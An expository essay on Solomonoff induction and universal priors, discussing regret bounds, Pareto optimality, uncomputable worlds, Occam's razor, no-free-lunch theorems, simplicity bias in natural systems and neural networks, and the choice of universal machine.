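The guarantee in the first row is useless, because someone who always gives both symbols probability 1/2 is never off by more than 0.5. Later rows give much more useful guarantees. The expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most 34.7/0.01, or about 3,500, over the whole infinite sequence. These figures are averages, so an unlucky observer could do worse, but Hutter reports that large overruns are very improbable. For a closely related measure of error, the chance that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by 20 or more is less than 1 in 20,000.

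A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text. A law that takes 10,000 characters to write down, at eight bits each, has a program of around 80,000 bits. If the observer only records whether each day is rainy or dry, 80,000 predictions take 219 years, and until then the regret bound guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin. But a single photograph can contain several million bits, so an observer with a camera could pass that point almost at once. How soon the guarantee becomes useful depends on how quickly the observer collects bits, compared with the length of the law's program.

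### Wrong guesses and lost bets

Sometimes an observer has to name the next symbol instead of giving a probability, and the natural choice is the symbol it considers more probable. In a world without chance, a wrong guess means that the observer gave the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit to the observer's total loss. An observer who can lose at most 100 bits can therefore make at most 100 wrong guesses.

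Hutter shows that no method can improve on this in general. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally weighted worlds, one for each string of 100 bits, then any rule for guessing the next bit makes 100 mistakes in one of them, because that world produces the opposite bit every time.

In worlds with chance, even a person who knows the law guesses wrong sometimes. If that person expects to make E mistakes, the mixture's expected number is greater by at most

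2L + 2√(EL), where L = ln(1/w)

For a 100-bit law, L is about 69. If someone who knows the law gets a third of 1,000,000 guesses wrong, someone using the mixture gets at most about 9,750 more wrong, which is just under 1 per cent of all the guesses. The excess can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of guesses. It eventually stops growing if the true probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2, because a small forecast error can change the guess only when the true probability is close to 1/2. If the probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least 1/6, Hutter's argument limits the total excess to about 2,500 mistakes.

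Hutter also works out how soon a gambler would profit. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. The dealer chooses which to throw by a fixed rule, such as following the digits of π. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knows the rule makes an average of 33 cents a round, while someone who guesses at random loses an average of 50 cents. Hutter shows that a player who bets according to the universal prior will have an expected profit after at most 229 rounds for each bit of the program that encodes the dealer's rule, or about 23,000 rounds for a 100-bit program. The bound is this large because the average profit per round is small compared with the random variation in winnings. The result assumes that the bets don't affect the dealer's choice of dice.

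### No predictor does better everywhere

The results so far compare the mixture with a person who knows the truth. We can also compare it with other methods that don't know the truth. Hutter proves that no predictor does at least as well as the mixture in every world in the class and strictly better in at least one. Economists would call the mixture *Pareto-optimal*.

If such a rival existed, the sum of its expected losses across all worlds, each multiplied by that world's weight, would be lower than the mixture's, because the rival does no worse in any world, does better in at least one, and every weight is positive. But this sum is exactly the expected loss calculated from the mixture's own probabilities, and the mixture's predictions minimize that loss, so no such rival exists.

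Pareto optimality excludes very few predictors. Every mixture with positive weights is Pareto optimal, including one with 99.9 per cent of its weight on "all zeros". Under logarithmic loss or squared error, a predictor that always gives each symbol probability 1/2 is also Pareto optimal, even though it never learns anything, because any predictor that differs from it does worse in the fair-coin world. Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for a good predictor, and he and Leike later found that every policy is Pareto optimal when an agent's actions affect the world.

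The proof also limits what a rival can gain by doing worse in some worlds. If a rival accepts one extra unit of loss in one world only, the most it can save in another world is the first world's weight divided by the second's. Suppose one world has a 10-bit program and another a 100-bit program. One extra unit of loss in the simpler world could in principle save up to 2⁹⁰ units in the more complex one, but one extra unit in the complex world can save at most 2⁻⁹⁰ units in the simpler one. None of these trades is an improvement under the prior's weights, though someone with different weights might reasonably accept one.

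### Reliable in computable worlds, or as good as any computable rival

All of this matters less if the world is not computable. Sterkenburg distinguishes two claims a defender might make for the mixture. The first, *reliability*, is that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. This requires the sequence to come from a computable measure. The second, *optimality*, is that the mixture does about as well as any computable predictor on the same data. This requires only that the rival predictors be computable.

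The regret bound supports the claim of optimality because it holds on every sequence. Any forecasting rule defines a measure, since multiplying its successive forecasts gives a probability for every string. If a program can carry out the rule, the measure is computable and the mixture contains it. We can therefore think of the mixture as a pool of predictors instead of a list of possible worlds. If a predictor's program is K bits long, the mixture loses at most K bits more than that predictor on any sequence, even one that no computable process would be likely to produce.

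The claim that predictors are computable is easier to defend than the claim that nature is. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, so far as he knew, nature does not share the computational limits of statisticians. A critic who agrees with him can still accept the ordinary Church–Turing thesis, which implies that any forecasting method people could actually write down and follow is computable. That thesis has much more support than its physical counterpart.

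Sterkenburg compares this move to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work, because the world might have no regularities to find. He argued that induction will succeed if any method can. His method was to use the frequency observed so far to estimate the long-run frequency. If there is a long-run frequency, these estimates must approach it.

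Sterkenburg finds Reichenbach's proposal unconvincing in the end, but considers the version based on a universal mixture more promising. The sequence 010101… shows one advantage. The frequency of ones approaches 1/2, so someone who forecasts only from that frequency will keep giving each symbol a probability of about 1/2. A predictor that uses the alternation does far better. The mixture contains such a predictor, so it will soon do nearly as well.

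Hutter illustrates what optimality achieves in an uncomputable world with a coin whose bias no program can approximate. The mixture doesn't include this coin, but Laplace's rule of succession is a computable way to forecast the tosses. Over a million tosses of a nearly fair coin, the rule is expected to lose only about 9 bits more than someone who knows the bias. The universal prior's expected extra loss is at most that amount plus the length of a program for Laplace's rule. Hutter's 2003 paper also covers worlds that are close to computable. If using some computable measure in place of the true one never adds more than a constant c to the expected total loss, the bound on the mixture's expected loss grows only by c.

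Sterkenburg points out that optimality in this sense does not guarantee that the mixture will converge to the right answers on a sequence whenever some predictor in the pool does. For any two universal priors, there are also sequences on which their forecasts never converge. The regret bound permits this because it limits only the running total, so losses at some steps can offset gains at others. The universal prior is also not computable, for reasons that go back to an argument by Hilary Putnam, so nobody can use it exactly.

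### Worlds that contain a halting oracle

In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) uses a story to test the case for universal priors. An advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and reports that some physical laws are not computable. The aliens offer to sell black boxes that work as *halting oracles*, which determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. The aliens provide one free sample, on condition that nobody opens it. Scientists test the box in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with its answers.

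The scientists might reasonably come to believe the aliens eventually, but an observer with a universal prior never could. That prior contains only computable sources, so it gives zero weight to the hypothesis that the box is a true halting oracle. However many tests the box passes, some computable explanation, such as a long table of stored answers, will always fit the answers so far. Each of these explanations would fail if the tests went on long enough, but the observer can never conclude that they all will.

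Dai returned to the problem in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), a mailing-list discussion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a universal prior is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution someone might use to think about the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. If a person's reasoning is computable, the mixture contains it, even when the reasoning is about things that are not computable.

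This is a good reply if the aim is to predict what the scientists will see. Suppose they learn to trust the box, so that when it answers that a program will halt, they expect the program to halt if they run it for long enough. A very short program in the mixture can follow the same rule by copying the box's answers, which are already part of the record. The mixture's predictions therefore start to follow the box's answers soon after the scientists' do. *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*, a later defence on the forum LessWrong, describes the hypotheses in the mixture as possible maps instead of possible territories. The mixture can use the uncomputable parts of the world only after observing them, but no human method could systematically predict them in advance either.

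The reply applies only if the mixture and its rival receive the same data. A person who privately consults a halting oracle can predict sequences that the mixture can't, but that person is no longer a computable predictor. The limit on how many more bits the mixture can lose than its rival also depends on the length of the rival's program. "Trust the box" takes a short program, but reproducing the judgement of a particular scientist might take trillions of bits, since a human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. If so, the limit is too high to mean much within a human lifetime.

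Part of Dai's objection holds even for short rules. The scientists have an opinion about what the box is as well as what it will do next. An observer with a universal prior can match their forecasts but can't share their opinion about what the box is. This matters to someone who wants a theory of rational belief, but not to someone who thinks, as Rathmanner and Hutter do, that theories matter to decisions only through their predictions.

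The guarantee for uncomputable worlds also covers forecasts but not forced guesses. In one uncomputable sequence, each bit is the one to which the universal prior assigns the lower probability. An observer who always guesses the likelier bit is wrong every time, while at any given point either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" has been right at least half the time. This is consistent with the regret bound because the mixture contains the fair coin, so its forecasts on this sequence must approach 1/2 quickly enough to keep the total loss within a few bits of the coin's. An observer who has to follow the remaining difference in probability, however small, gets every guess wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get about half right. Hutter's limits on wrong guesses do not apply, because they assume that the sequence comes from a measure in the mixture.

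*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives a reason to doubt that adding worlds with halting oracles to the class of hypotheses would end the difficulty. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A prior built from every hypothesis that such a language can describe would give zero weight to a box that correctly answers every question in the language, because the language cannot describe that box. A richer language could describe it, but would face the same problem with a more powerful box.

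### Early predictions and particular moments

Even in a computable world, the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. In a world without chance whose law has a 100-bit program, the bound allows the observer to guess the first 100 bits wrong. Hutter grants that predictions from short records can be arbitrary, and that the bounds on total error give no guarantee about the next symbol after any fixed number of observations. The bound also depends on the universal machine, and on a contrived one even a simple law might need a program of a billion bits.

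The losses can also come late. The small mixture with three hypotheses gave a weight of 1/256 to "ten zeros, then ones for ever", so if that hypothesis is true, the regret can be at most 8 bits. The actual losses are smaller, because the three weights add up to less than one:

| Stage | Bits lost by the small mixture |
|---|---|
| The ten zeros together | 0.58 |
| The first 1 | 6.00 |
| All later ones together | 0.02 |

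After ten zeros, the observer has a nearly perfect record, and nothing in it indicates that the next prediction will be by far the worst of the whole sequence. If the true law has a turning point much later, the bound guarantees that the observer will recover quickly afterward, but not that the observer will predict the change.

Hutter offers a partial remedy, a bound on future errors. Apart from a small constant, it depends on the length of the shortest program for the law that can read the observations so far, and on the complexity of the number of observations. Suppose every observation is the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is nearly 700,000 units, because the law's program has to contain the image. After one observation, however, the program can copy the image from the record, so it can be very short, and the new bound allows only a few more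 errors.

The error bound explains why a universal prior usually predicts reliably after a long and varied record. But observers cannot use the bound to calculate how far to trust their next forecast, because the remaining error depends on how much of the true law the record has already revealed, and they do not know that law.

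## Whether the preference for simple worlds is earned or assumed

The error bounds hold for any mixture that gives every computable measure a positive weight, whether or not simpler measures get larger weights. Yet defenders of universal priors often present the preference for short programs as central to the method, and as a mathematical version of Occam's razor. If the mathematics does not justify that preference, the preference is an assumption about the world, and an observer who knows nothing needs some other reason to make it.

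### Shorter programs and Occam's razor

In the machine form of the universal prior, each extra bit in a program halves its weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of a million ones, which takes only a few words to describe, with a record of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits. If a 100-bit program prints the ones, the universal prior gives that string a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A typical record of tosses gets a probability closer to 2^(−1,000,000).

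A universal prior favors simple worlds, so it usually assigns a higher probability to the next bit that makes the whole record easier to compress. After a long run of 010101…, the more probable bit is the one that continues the alternation, because the other would require a longer program that includes an exception.

The same weighting penalises hypotheses that only memorise the data. A program can fit any record by storing it as a table, but a table of n patternless bits takes about n bits of program, so its weight is roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Lattimore and Hutter note that such tables tend to predict worse than a simple rule that fits the same data.

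People understand Occam's razor either as practical advice or as a claim about knowledge. Hardly anyone objects to the advice, which is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The claim that preferring simple hypotheses is more likely to lead to the truth is much harder to defend, and a prior that makes simple worlds more probable relies on it.

### The counting argument

One defence of the preference for simple worlds is that an observer with infinitely many hypotheses cannot avoid it. At most ten hypotheses can have a probability of 0.1 or more, because eleven would add up to more than one. By the same reasoning, only finitely many hypotheses can reach any given threshold above zero, and all the others fall below it.

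For any positive threshold, only finitely many programs have weights that reach it, so every program longer than the longest of these falls below it. The weights must therefore shrink towards zero as programs get longer. Anyone who spreads probability over all programs must eventually favour short ones, even if they reject Occam's razor.

This argument shows that the weights must eventually fall towards zero, but it gives no reason to list the programs by length. An observer could give longer programs more weight than shorter ones up to a length of a million bits, and let the weights fall only after that. This observer would not treat simpler worlds as likelier in any case they could examine. An observer could also assign weights by the usual rule and then shuffle them among the programs at random. The shuffled weights would still shrink towards zero along the list, because the argument applies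 to every way of listing the programs.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, and their weights cannot add up to more than one, so their average weight is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The average weight therefore has to fall with length about as steeply as it does under the universal prior. But one particular 100-bit program could still have a weight of one half.

### What the razor adds to the proof

Another defence appeals to the accuracy of universal priors. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg reconstructs an argument that he finds suggested in many writings on the subject, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. It has two premises:

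1. Predictors based on a universal machine with random input have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. These predictors are reliable in essentially every case.

The conclusion is that predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable, which would justify the razor.

Sterkenburg's objection uses the theorem that these predictors are exactly the mixtures that give a positive, semicomputable weight to every semicomputable source. This second description makes no reference to program length. "In essentially every case" means precisely whenever the data come from a semicomputable source. With these descriptions substituted into the argument, the first premise is that the predictors assume a semicomputable source, and the second is that they are reliable if there is one. The conclusion is then that predictors which make an assumption are reliable when the assumption is true. Sterkenburg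 adds that the same holds for every countable class of hypotheses, so the proof does not depend on choosing semicomputable sources in particular.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg argues that the prior is guaranteed to be reliable because of dominance, a property it has however it is described. He thinks Occam's razor adds nothing to this explanation.

He also argues that advice to favour simplicity has no content until someone specifies a code, because every predictor favours what is simple in its own code. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability p has a description of about −log₂ p bits. Suppose someone is convinced, for no good reason, that a particular string of 1,000 jumbled bits has probability 1/4. They can use a code that gives this string a two-bit description, making it one of the simplest strings in that code.

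A defender can reply that a larger weight on the true law makes the regret bound tighter, even though a bound exists whatever the weights are. This is correct, and it matters to anyone with limited time. But the counting argument also applies to small losses. In a world without chance, a predictor that loses at most 20 bits in total must have given the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. At most 2²⁰ sequences can have that much probability, so no predictor can do this well in more than about a million such worlds.

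Choosing a prior therefore means choosing the worlds in which to learn quickly. Favoring worlds with short programs makes sense if they are more probable than others, or if the observer has more to gain from predicting well in them, but the regret bound supports neither claim.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no choice of worlds is better than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. The table below compares three methods that guess T on the first day.

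| What happens | Errors: always guess T | Errors: same as yesterday | Errors: opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. The other 125 methods have the same totals. For any given method, each pattern of right and wrong guesses can occur in only one history, so every method produces the same eight patterns. If all the histories are equally probable, every method gets half its guesses wrong on average, including methods that expect the future to be the opposite of the past.

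The same reasoning applies to classifying objects from labelled examples. Lattimore and Hutter show that if all possible labellings are equally likely, every method misclassifies the same expected share of new objects, which is one half for two classes and 25/26 for the letters of the alphabet. Wolpert concluded that, on average, all learning algorithms are equivalent.

The usual reply is that this average relies on the uniform measure, which assumes that past observations carry no information about future ones. Rathmanner and Hutter call this assumption absurd for the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who have no wish to defend universal priors, agree that it has no good motivation and describe it as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

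Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, express the reply in terms of compression. If all strings of a given length are equally probable, the chance that one has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most one in 524,288. To test real data, they trained classifiers on image and tabular datasets, then counted the bits needed to describe each classifier and correct its errors. For most datasets, the total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. They conclude that real labels almost certainly do not come from a uniform distribution.

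An observer who was certain of the uniform distribution would regard the compressibility of past data as a coincidence with no bearing on the next bit. That compressibility can persuade people to favor simple worlds only if they already gave some probability to worlds with patterns.

A better reason to give patterned worlds some probability comes from logarithmic loss. The equivalence of all methods depends on counting wrong guesses, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold for other measures of error. A predictor that always gives both symbols probability 1/2 loses exactly one bit per observation. A mixture that gives the fair coin a weight of 1/8 and "all zeros" a weight of 1/4 loses at most three bits more than this predictor on any sequence, however long. On a sequence of a thousand zeros, the mixture loses at most two bits while the other predictor loses a thousand, and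 the gap keeps growing as the run of zeros gets longer.

This argument supports giving weight to some patterned worlds, but it works equally well for any pattern. If we replace "all zeros" with a jumbled sequence that takes a million bits to describe, the possible loss is still three bits.

Lattimore and Hutter tried to show directly that the universal prior provides a "free lunch". In their setup, each object in a collection belongs to one of two classes, and the observer sees all but a fixed number of the labels. If the universal prior determines how probable each labelling is, and the collection is large enough, some method gets fewer than half of the hidden labels wrong on average. They call the result extremely weak because the advantage over guessing may be tiny.

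They also show how a preference for simplicity can fail in a simple world. Take the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and let the label of each string be its first bit. An observer who sees the labels of the first eight strings sees only zeros. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong about the other eight. If the observer sees a random selection of labels instead, the simplest rule that fits is much more likely to be the true one.

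Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw the more modest lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems that every rule for predicting from data favours some patterns over others. A method can still be justified relative to a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. The regret bound provides this kind of justification, since it guarantees success relative to the predictors in the mixture and their weights. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that no such set has an absolute justification. The set behind a universal prior is unusually large, but the weights within it still favour some worlds over others.

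### Random inputs and simple outputs

If the preference for simplicity needs support from outside the mathematics of prediction, nature might provide it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied systems that turn an input into an output, such as the chemistry that folds a strand of RNA into a shape. They asked which outputs appear when the inputs are random. For a universal machine, a theorem of Levin's gives the answer: the probability of an output is 2^(−K), up to a constant factor, where K is the output's complexity. Natural systems are not universal machines, so Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result:

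P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input produces x, and K̃(x) is an estimate of x's complexity from a standard compression method, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. The constants a and b depend on the system.

The derivation describes an output using the rules of the system that produced it. Someone who knows the rules can run every possible input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give the most probable outputs the shortest code names. An output with probability 1/1,024 then needs a code name of about eleven bits. If the rules are also short, the rules and the code name together make a short description of the output, so a probable output must be simple.

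They tested the prediction on several systems, including these four:

| System | Random input | Output | Share of outputs that half of all inputs produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A sequence of 55 bases | Which bases bond with each other | Less than 0.1% |
| A cell's daily rhythm | 15 parameters, each with eight possible values | Whether a concentration rises or falls at each of 50 steps | 2% |
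| A financial trading model | Random market movements | Whether a price is above or below its normal level at each of 40 steps | 0.6% |
| A model of plant growth | A growth rule of up to nine symbols | A branching shape | 3% |

There are about 10³³ RNA sequences of this length and about 10¹³ shapes. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences by computer and estimated the probability of each resulting shape. In all four systems, the most probable outputs were simple, and the highest probability at each level of complexity decreased with complexity roughly as predicted.

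Probability declined less steeply with complexity than in a universal prior. For RNA, where a is 0.32, ten extra bits of estimated complexity lower the ceiling on probability by a factor of about 9. The factor is about 64 for the trading model and 2.5 for the plants, compared with 1,024 if each extra bit halves the weight. This is also only a ceiling, and many simple outputs were rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* suggests that outputs fall far below the ceiling because they come from unusually simple inputs, of which there are few.

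Dingle and colleagues found different behaviour in one system, which used a 32-by-32 grid of random +1s and −1s to turn 32-bit inputs into 32-bit outputs. More than half the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. The grid takes about a thousand bits to describe, and its details determined which outputs were common. When they instead built the grid by repeating a single row, shifted one place each time, the preference for simple outputs appeared if the first row was simple enough.

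Later work has reported simplicity bias in more systems. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) reports it in bit strings made from the successive values of a mathematical model. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* lists natural protein structures and time series from natural data among other examples, but adds that nobody has yet determined which systems will show the bias.

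In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a preference helps with learning. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes to fit examples. The main experiment used small networks that answer yes or no to each of the 128 strings of seven bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible sets of answers. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the parameters and recorded the resulting sets of answers. They could strengthen or weaken the preference for simplicity by changing how widely the parameters varied.

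With the strong preference, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability of a particular set of answers. But the number of sets doubles with each extra bit, so a random network was about equally likely to produce a set of any complexity. With the weak preference, the simplest sets were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average set, but nearly all random networks produced complex sets because there are so many more of them.

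The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. When the correct answers followed a simple rule, networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors than those with the weak one. The advantage shrank as the rule became more complex, and both did badly on very complex rules. A learner with no preference, which chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ sets of answers that fit the training examples, did no better than chance. Mingard and colleagues note that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, all three learners would do equally badly on average over every possible set of correct answers.

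The experiment shows that a preference for simplicity helps when the truth is simple. Mingard and colleagues go further and suggest that, because neural networks succeed at so many scientific problems, the networks' preferences must reflect something deep about the structure of the natural world. They also see a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the match between these networks and real data interesting, but doubts that treating their preference as a stand-in for a universal one helps. The researchers measured a preference for strings that a particular compression method shortens, and he thinks the useful question is which kinds of data this preference suits.

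### Evidence and total ignorance

A prior for total ignorance must be set before any observation. Someone who has read about RNA and neural networks is no longer totally ignorant and should update on what they have learned. They could use these findings to set the weights for a new problem, but those weights would reflect evidence about our world. Expecting an unexamined world to resemble the examined ones is also an inductive inference, and the prior is supposed to explain why such inferences are reasonable.

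Part of the case does not depend on observation, because Dingle and colleagues derived their bound mathematically. But the proof assumes that the rules of the system are short. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) likewise states that the connection between probability and complexity disappears if the rules can be arbitrarily complex. The bound explains why a world with simple laws would contain mostly simple patterns, but it gives no reason to expect simple laws.

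The choice of systems also limits what the experiments can show about laws. Researchers can only simulate systems whose rules they have written down, which favours systems with short rules. Dingle and colleagues leave open how many of the patterns in science and engineering come from simple systems. A biologist guessing how an unfamiliar strand of RNA folds has good reason to expect a simple shape, because the rules of folding are short and well understood. But an observer who knows nothing about their world cannot tell whether it is more like RNA or the random grid.

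## The arbitrary machine and the missing algorithm

The two best-known objections to universal priors are that there are infinitely many of them, one for each universal machine, and that no program can compute any of them. Defenders usually answer that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, and that observers can approximate a prior they cannot compute. Each answer is partly convincing, but it is hard to rely on both at once.

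### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Any universal machine can imitate any other. Suppose a program of c bits makes machine U imitate machine V. If we put those c bits in front of any program written for V, U prints what V would have printed. Every string s therefore satisfies

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c

where K_U(s) and K_V(s) are the complexities of s on the two machines. This is the *invariance theorem*. By the same construction, the prior for U never gives a string less than 2^(−c) times the probability that the prior for V gives it.

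The constant c is the same for every string, so it matters less for longer ones. If c is 100, it adds at most 0.0001 bits per symbol to the complexity of a million-bit string. But nothing limits the size of c, and Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so its prior gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s whenever its input begins with 0, and otherwise skip the first bit and treat the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but its prior gives s a probability above 1/2.

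The theorem holds for this pair. The odd machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one, because the imitation program has to contain s. Sterkenburg points out that the two complexities per symbol converge if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer records, but the two complexities can differ by any amount if we fix the record first and then choose the machines.

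The regret bound gives no reason to avoid the odd machine, absurd as it looks. Its prior gives every sequence at least half the probability that the ordinary prior does, so an observer who uses it loses at most one bit more in total. The bet on s is foolish but does little harm, because a typical record departs from s within a few symbols, and from then on the observer predicts just as the ordinary machine's prior would. A built-in hypothesis does more harm if it agrees with the data until an important prediction and then gets that prediction wrong.

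### Green emeralds and grue ones

In the small mixture of three hypotheses, "all zeros" had a weight of 1/4 and "ten zeros, then ones for ever" had a weight of 1/256, because their programs were two bits and eight bits long. Another machine could just as well reverse those lengths, which would swap the two weights and leave the fair coin's weight at 1/8.

| Zeros seen so far | Next bit is 1: original weights | Next bit is 1: swapped weights |
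|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.984 |
| 11 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

Two observers who use these mixtures make identical forecasts for the first ten symbols. For the eleventh, one is 98.4 per cent sure of another 0 and the other is 98.4 per cent sure of a 1, although both have seen the same data and calculated correctly. The probabilities that the two mixtures assign to any sequence differ by at most a factor of 64, so the mixtures are close by the standard of the invariance theorem.

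The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for ordinary language. He called a thing *grue* if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Which word is simpler depends on the language one starts with. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning observation, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if already observed, green if not) would have to define "green" as grue if already observed and bleen if not.

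If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, someone who has seen ten green emeralds has seen ten zeros. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green predicts only zeros, while the grue hypothesis predicts ones after the first ten zeros. Neth writes both hypotheses as Python programs, which take two lines and six lines respectively, but he adds that the grue program would be shorter on a machine with different basic operations. He argues that without a principled reason to prefer one machine, Solomonoff's framework gives an observer no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

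*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) summarises Rudolf Carnap's answer to Goodman as the view that the right choice of basic predicates settles which properties we may project into the future. Carnap spent decades trying to construct a logic of induction, but on this view the choice of language determines much of what one might have expected the logic to determine. Someone who defends a universal prior by saying that Python is a sensible language is relying on the choice of language in the same way.

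The regret bound limits how often an observer using a grue-like machine can guess wrong, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss. With a weight of 1/256 on "all zeros", the observer can wrongly expect a 1 at most eight times in a run of zeros. On a machine where "all zeros" takes a thousand bits, the observer could make that mistake a thousand times.

### The search for a natural machine

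Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance. A machine with a one-bit program for a long jumbled string must have the string built in, and its designer must have known the string beforehand. They suggest calling a machine natural if a short program can imitate it on some agreed reference machine. The machine with a million coin tosses built in would not count as natural.

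They admit that the test is circular, because the reference machine would itself have to be natural. The test also doesn't specify what counts as short, and a grue-like machine would probably pass, because swapping the codes of two simple hypotheses takes only a short instruction. In the small mixture, that swap is enough to reverse the forecast.

Müller tried to escape the circle by letting the machines determine one another's weights, on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. After a universal machine reads one bit, it acts as a new machine on the rest of the input. For at least one of the two possible bits, this new machine is also universal. We can therefore walk randomly among the universal machines, tossing a coin whenever both bits lead to one. The walk goes straight from the odd machine with s built in to the ordinary machine, but returning requires a particular sequence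 of about a million bits. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging the machines' priors with these weights would give a prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice.

The walk does not settle down. Müller constructed a series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, that works like a trap. At machine Mᵢ, the walk reads i more bits. If they are all 0, it escapes to an ordinary machine, and otherwise it arrives at Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of escape is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃ and so on, so the chance of never escaping is

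1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29

The walk can drift away like this and never return, so the long-run share of time it spends at each machine is zero, and these shares cannot be used as weights.

Leaving out some machines can make the walk settle down, but the answer then depends on which ones remain. Müller shows that if the walk settles down for one set of machines, it also does so for the set produced by systematically renaming all their outputs. He argues that renaming will make every other attempt fail too. For example, a description of a box of gas can list either positions or velocities first. A program can convert one list into the other, yet the two may differ in complexity, and nothing in the mathematics makes one of them correct.

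Only the failure of the random walk is a theorem. The wider conclusion depends on treating all computable renamings alike. An observer in total ignorance can't object that some descriptions fit the world better than others, because that would require knowledge of the world. Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for a long time, but according to Sterkenburg, he eventually accepted the choice of machine as an unavoidable and subjective part of the observer's prior information. This position is consistent, but it comes close to the mainstream Bayesian view that a prior expresses a person's own inductive assumptions.

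### Waiting for the data to decide

Even if the choice of machine is subjective, it may stop mattering. Neth sets out the argument, treating universal priors as measures. Any two give probability zero to exactly the same events, because each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem then implies that two observers with such priors are both certain their disagreements will shrink to zero. This applies to statements about the whole future, such as "every later emerald will be green", as well as to the next symbol. Both observers assign probability zero to the exceptions, the sequences on which their priors never come to agree.

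A bigger weakness is that the theorem sets no timetable. Carnap studied a family of rules that generalises Laplace's rule of succession. After n symbols, of which s are ones, the probability of another 1 is

(s + λ/2)/(n + λ)

where a higher λ makes the observer slower to learn, and λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. After 1,000 symbols, nobody whose λ is 20 or less can be more than 0.01 away from the observed frequency. Such observers can work out in advance when they will nearly agree. Two observers with universal priors can agree for as long as you like and then disagree completely about the next symbol, as the swapped mixtures did.

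Rathmanner and Hutter suggest two ways to shorten the wait. An observer can put existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the new data. The whole record is then long even if the new data are only a few symbols, so the machine has less influence. Alternatively, the observer can give the machine this knowledge as an extra input, so that hypotheses that are easy to state with its help get shorter programs. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory.

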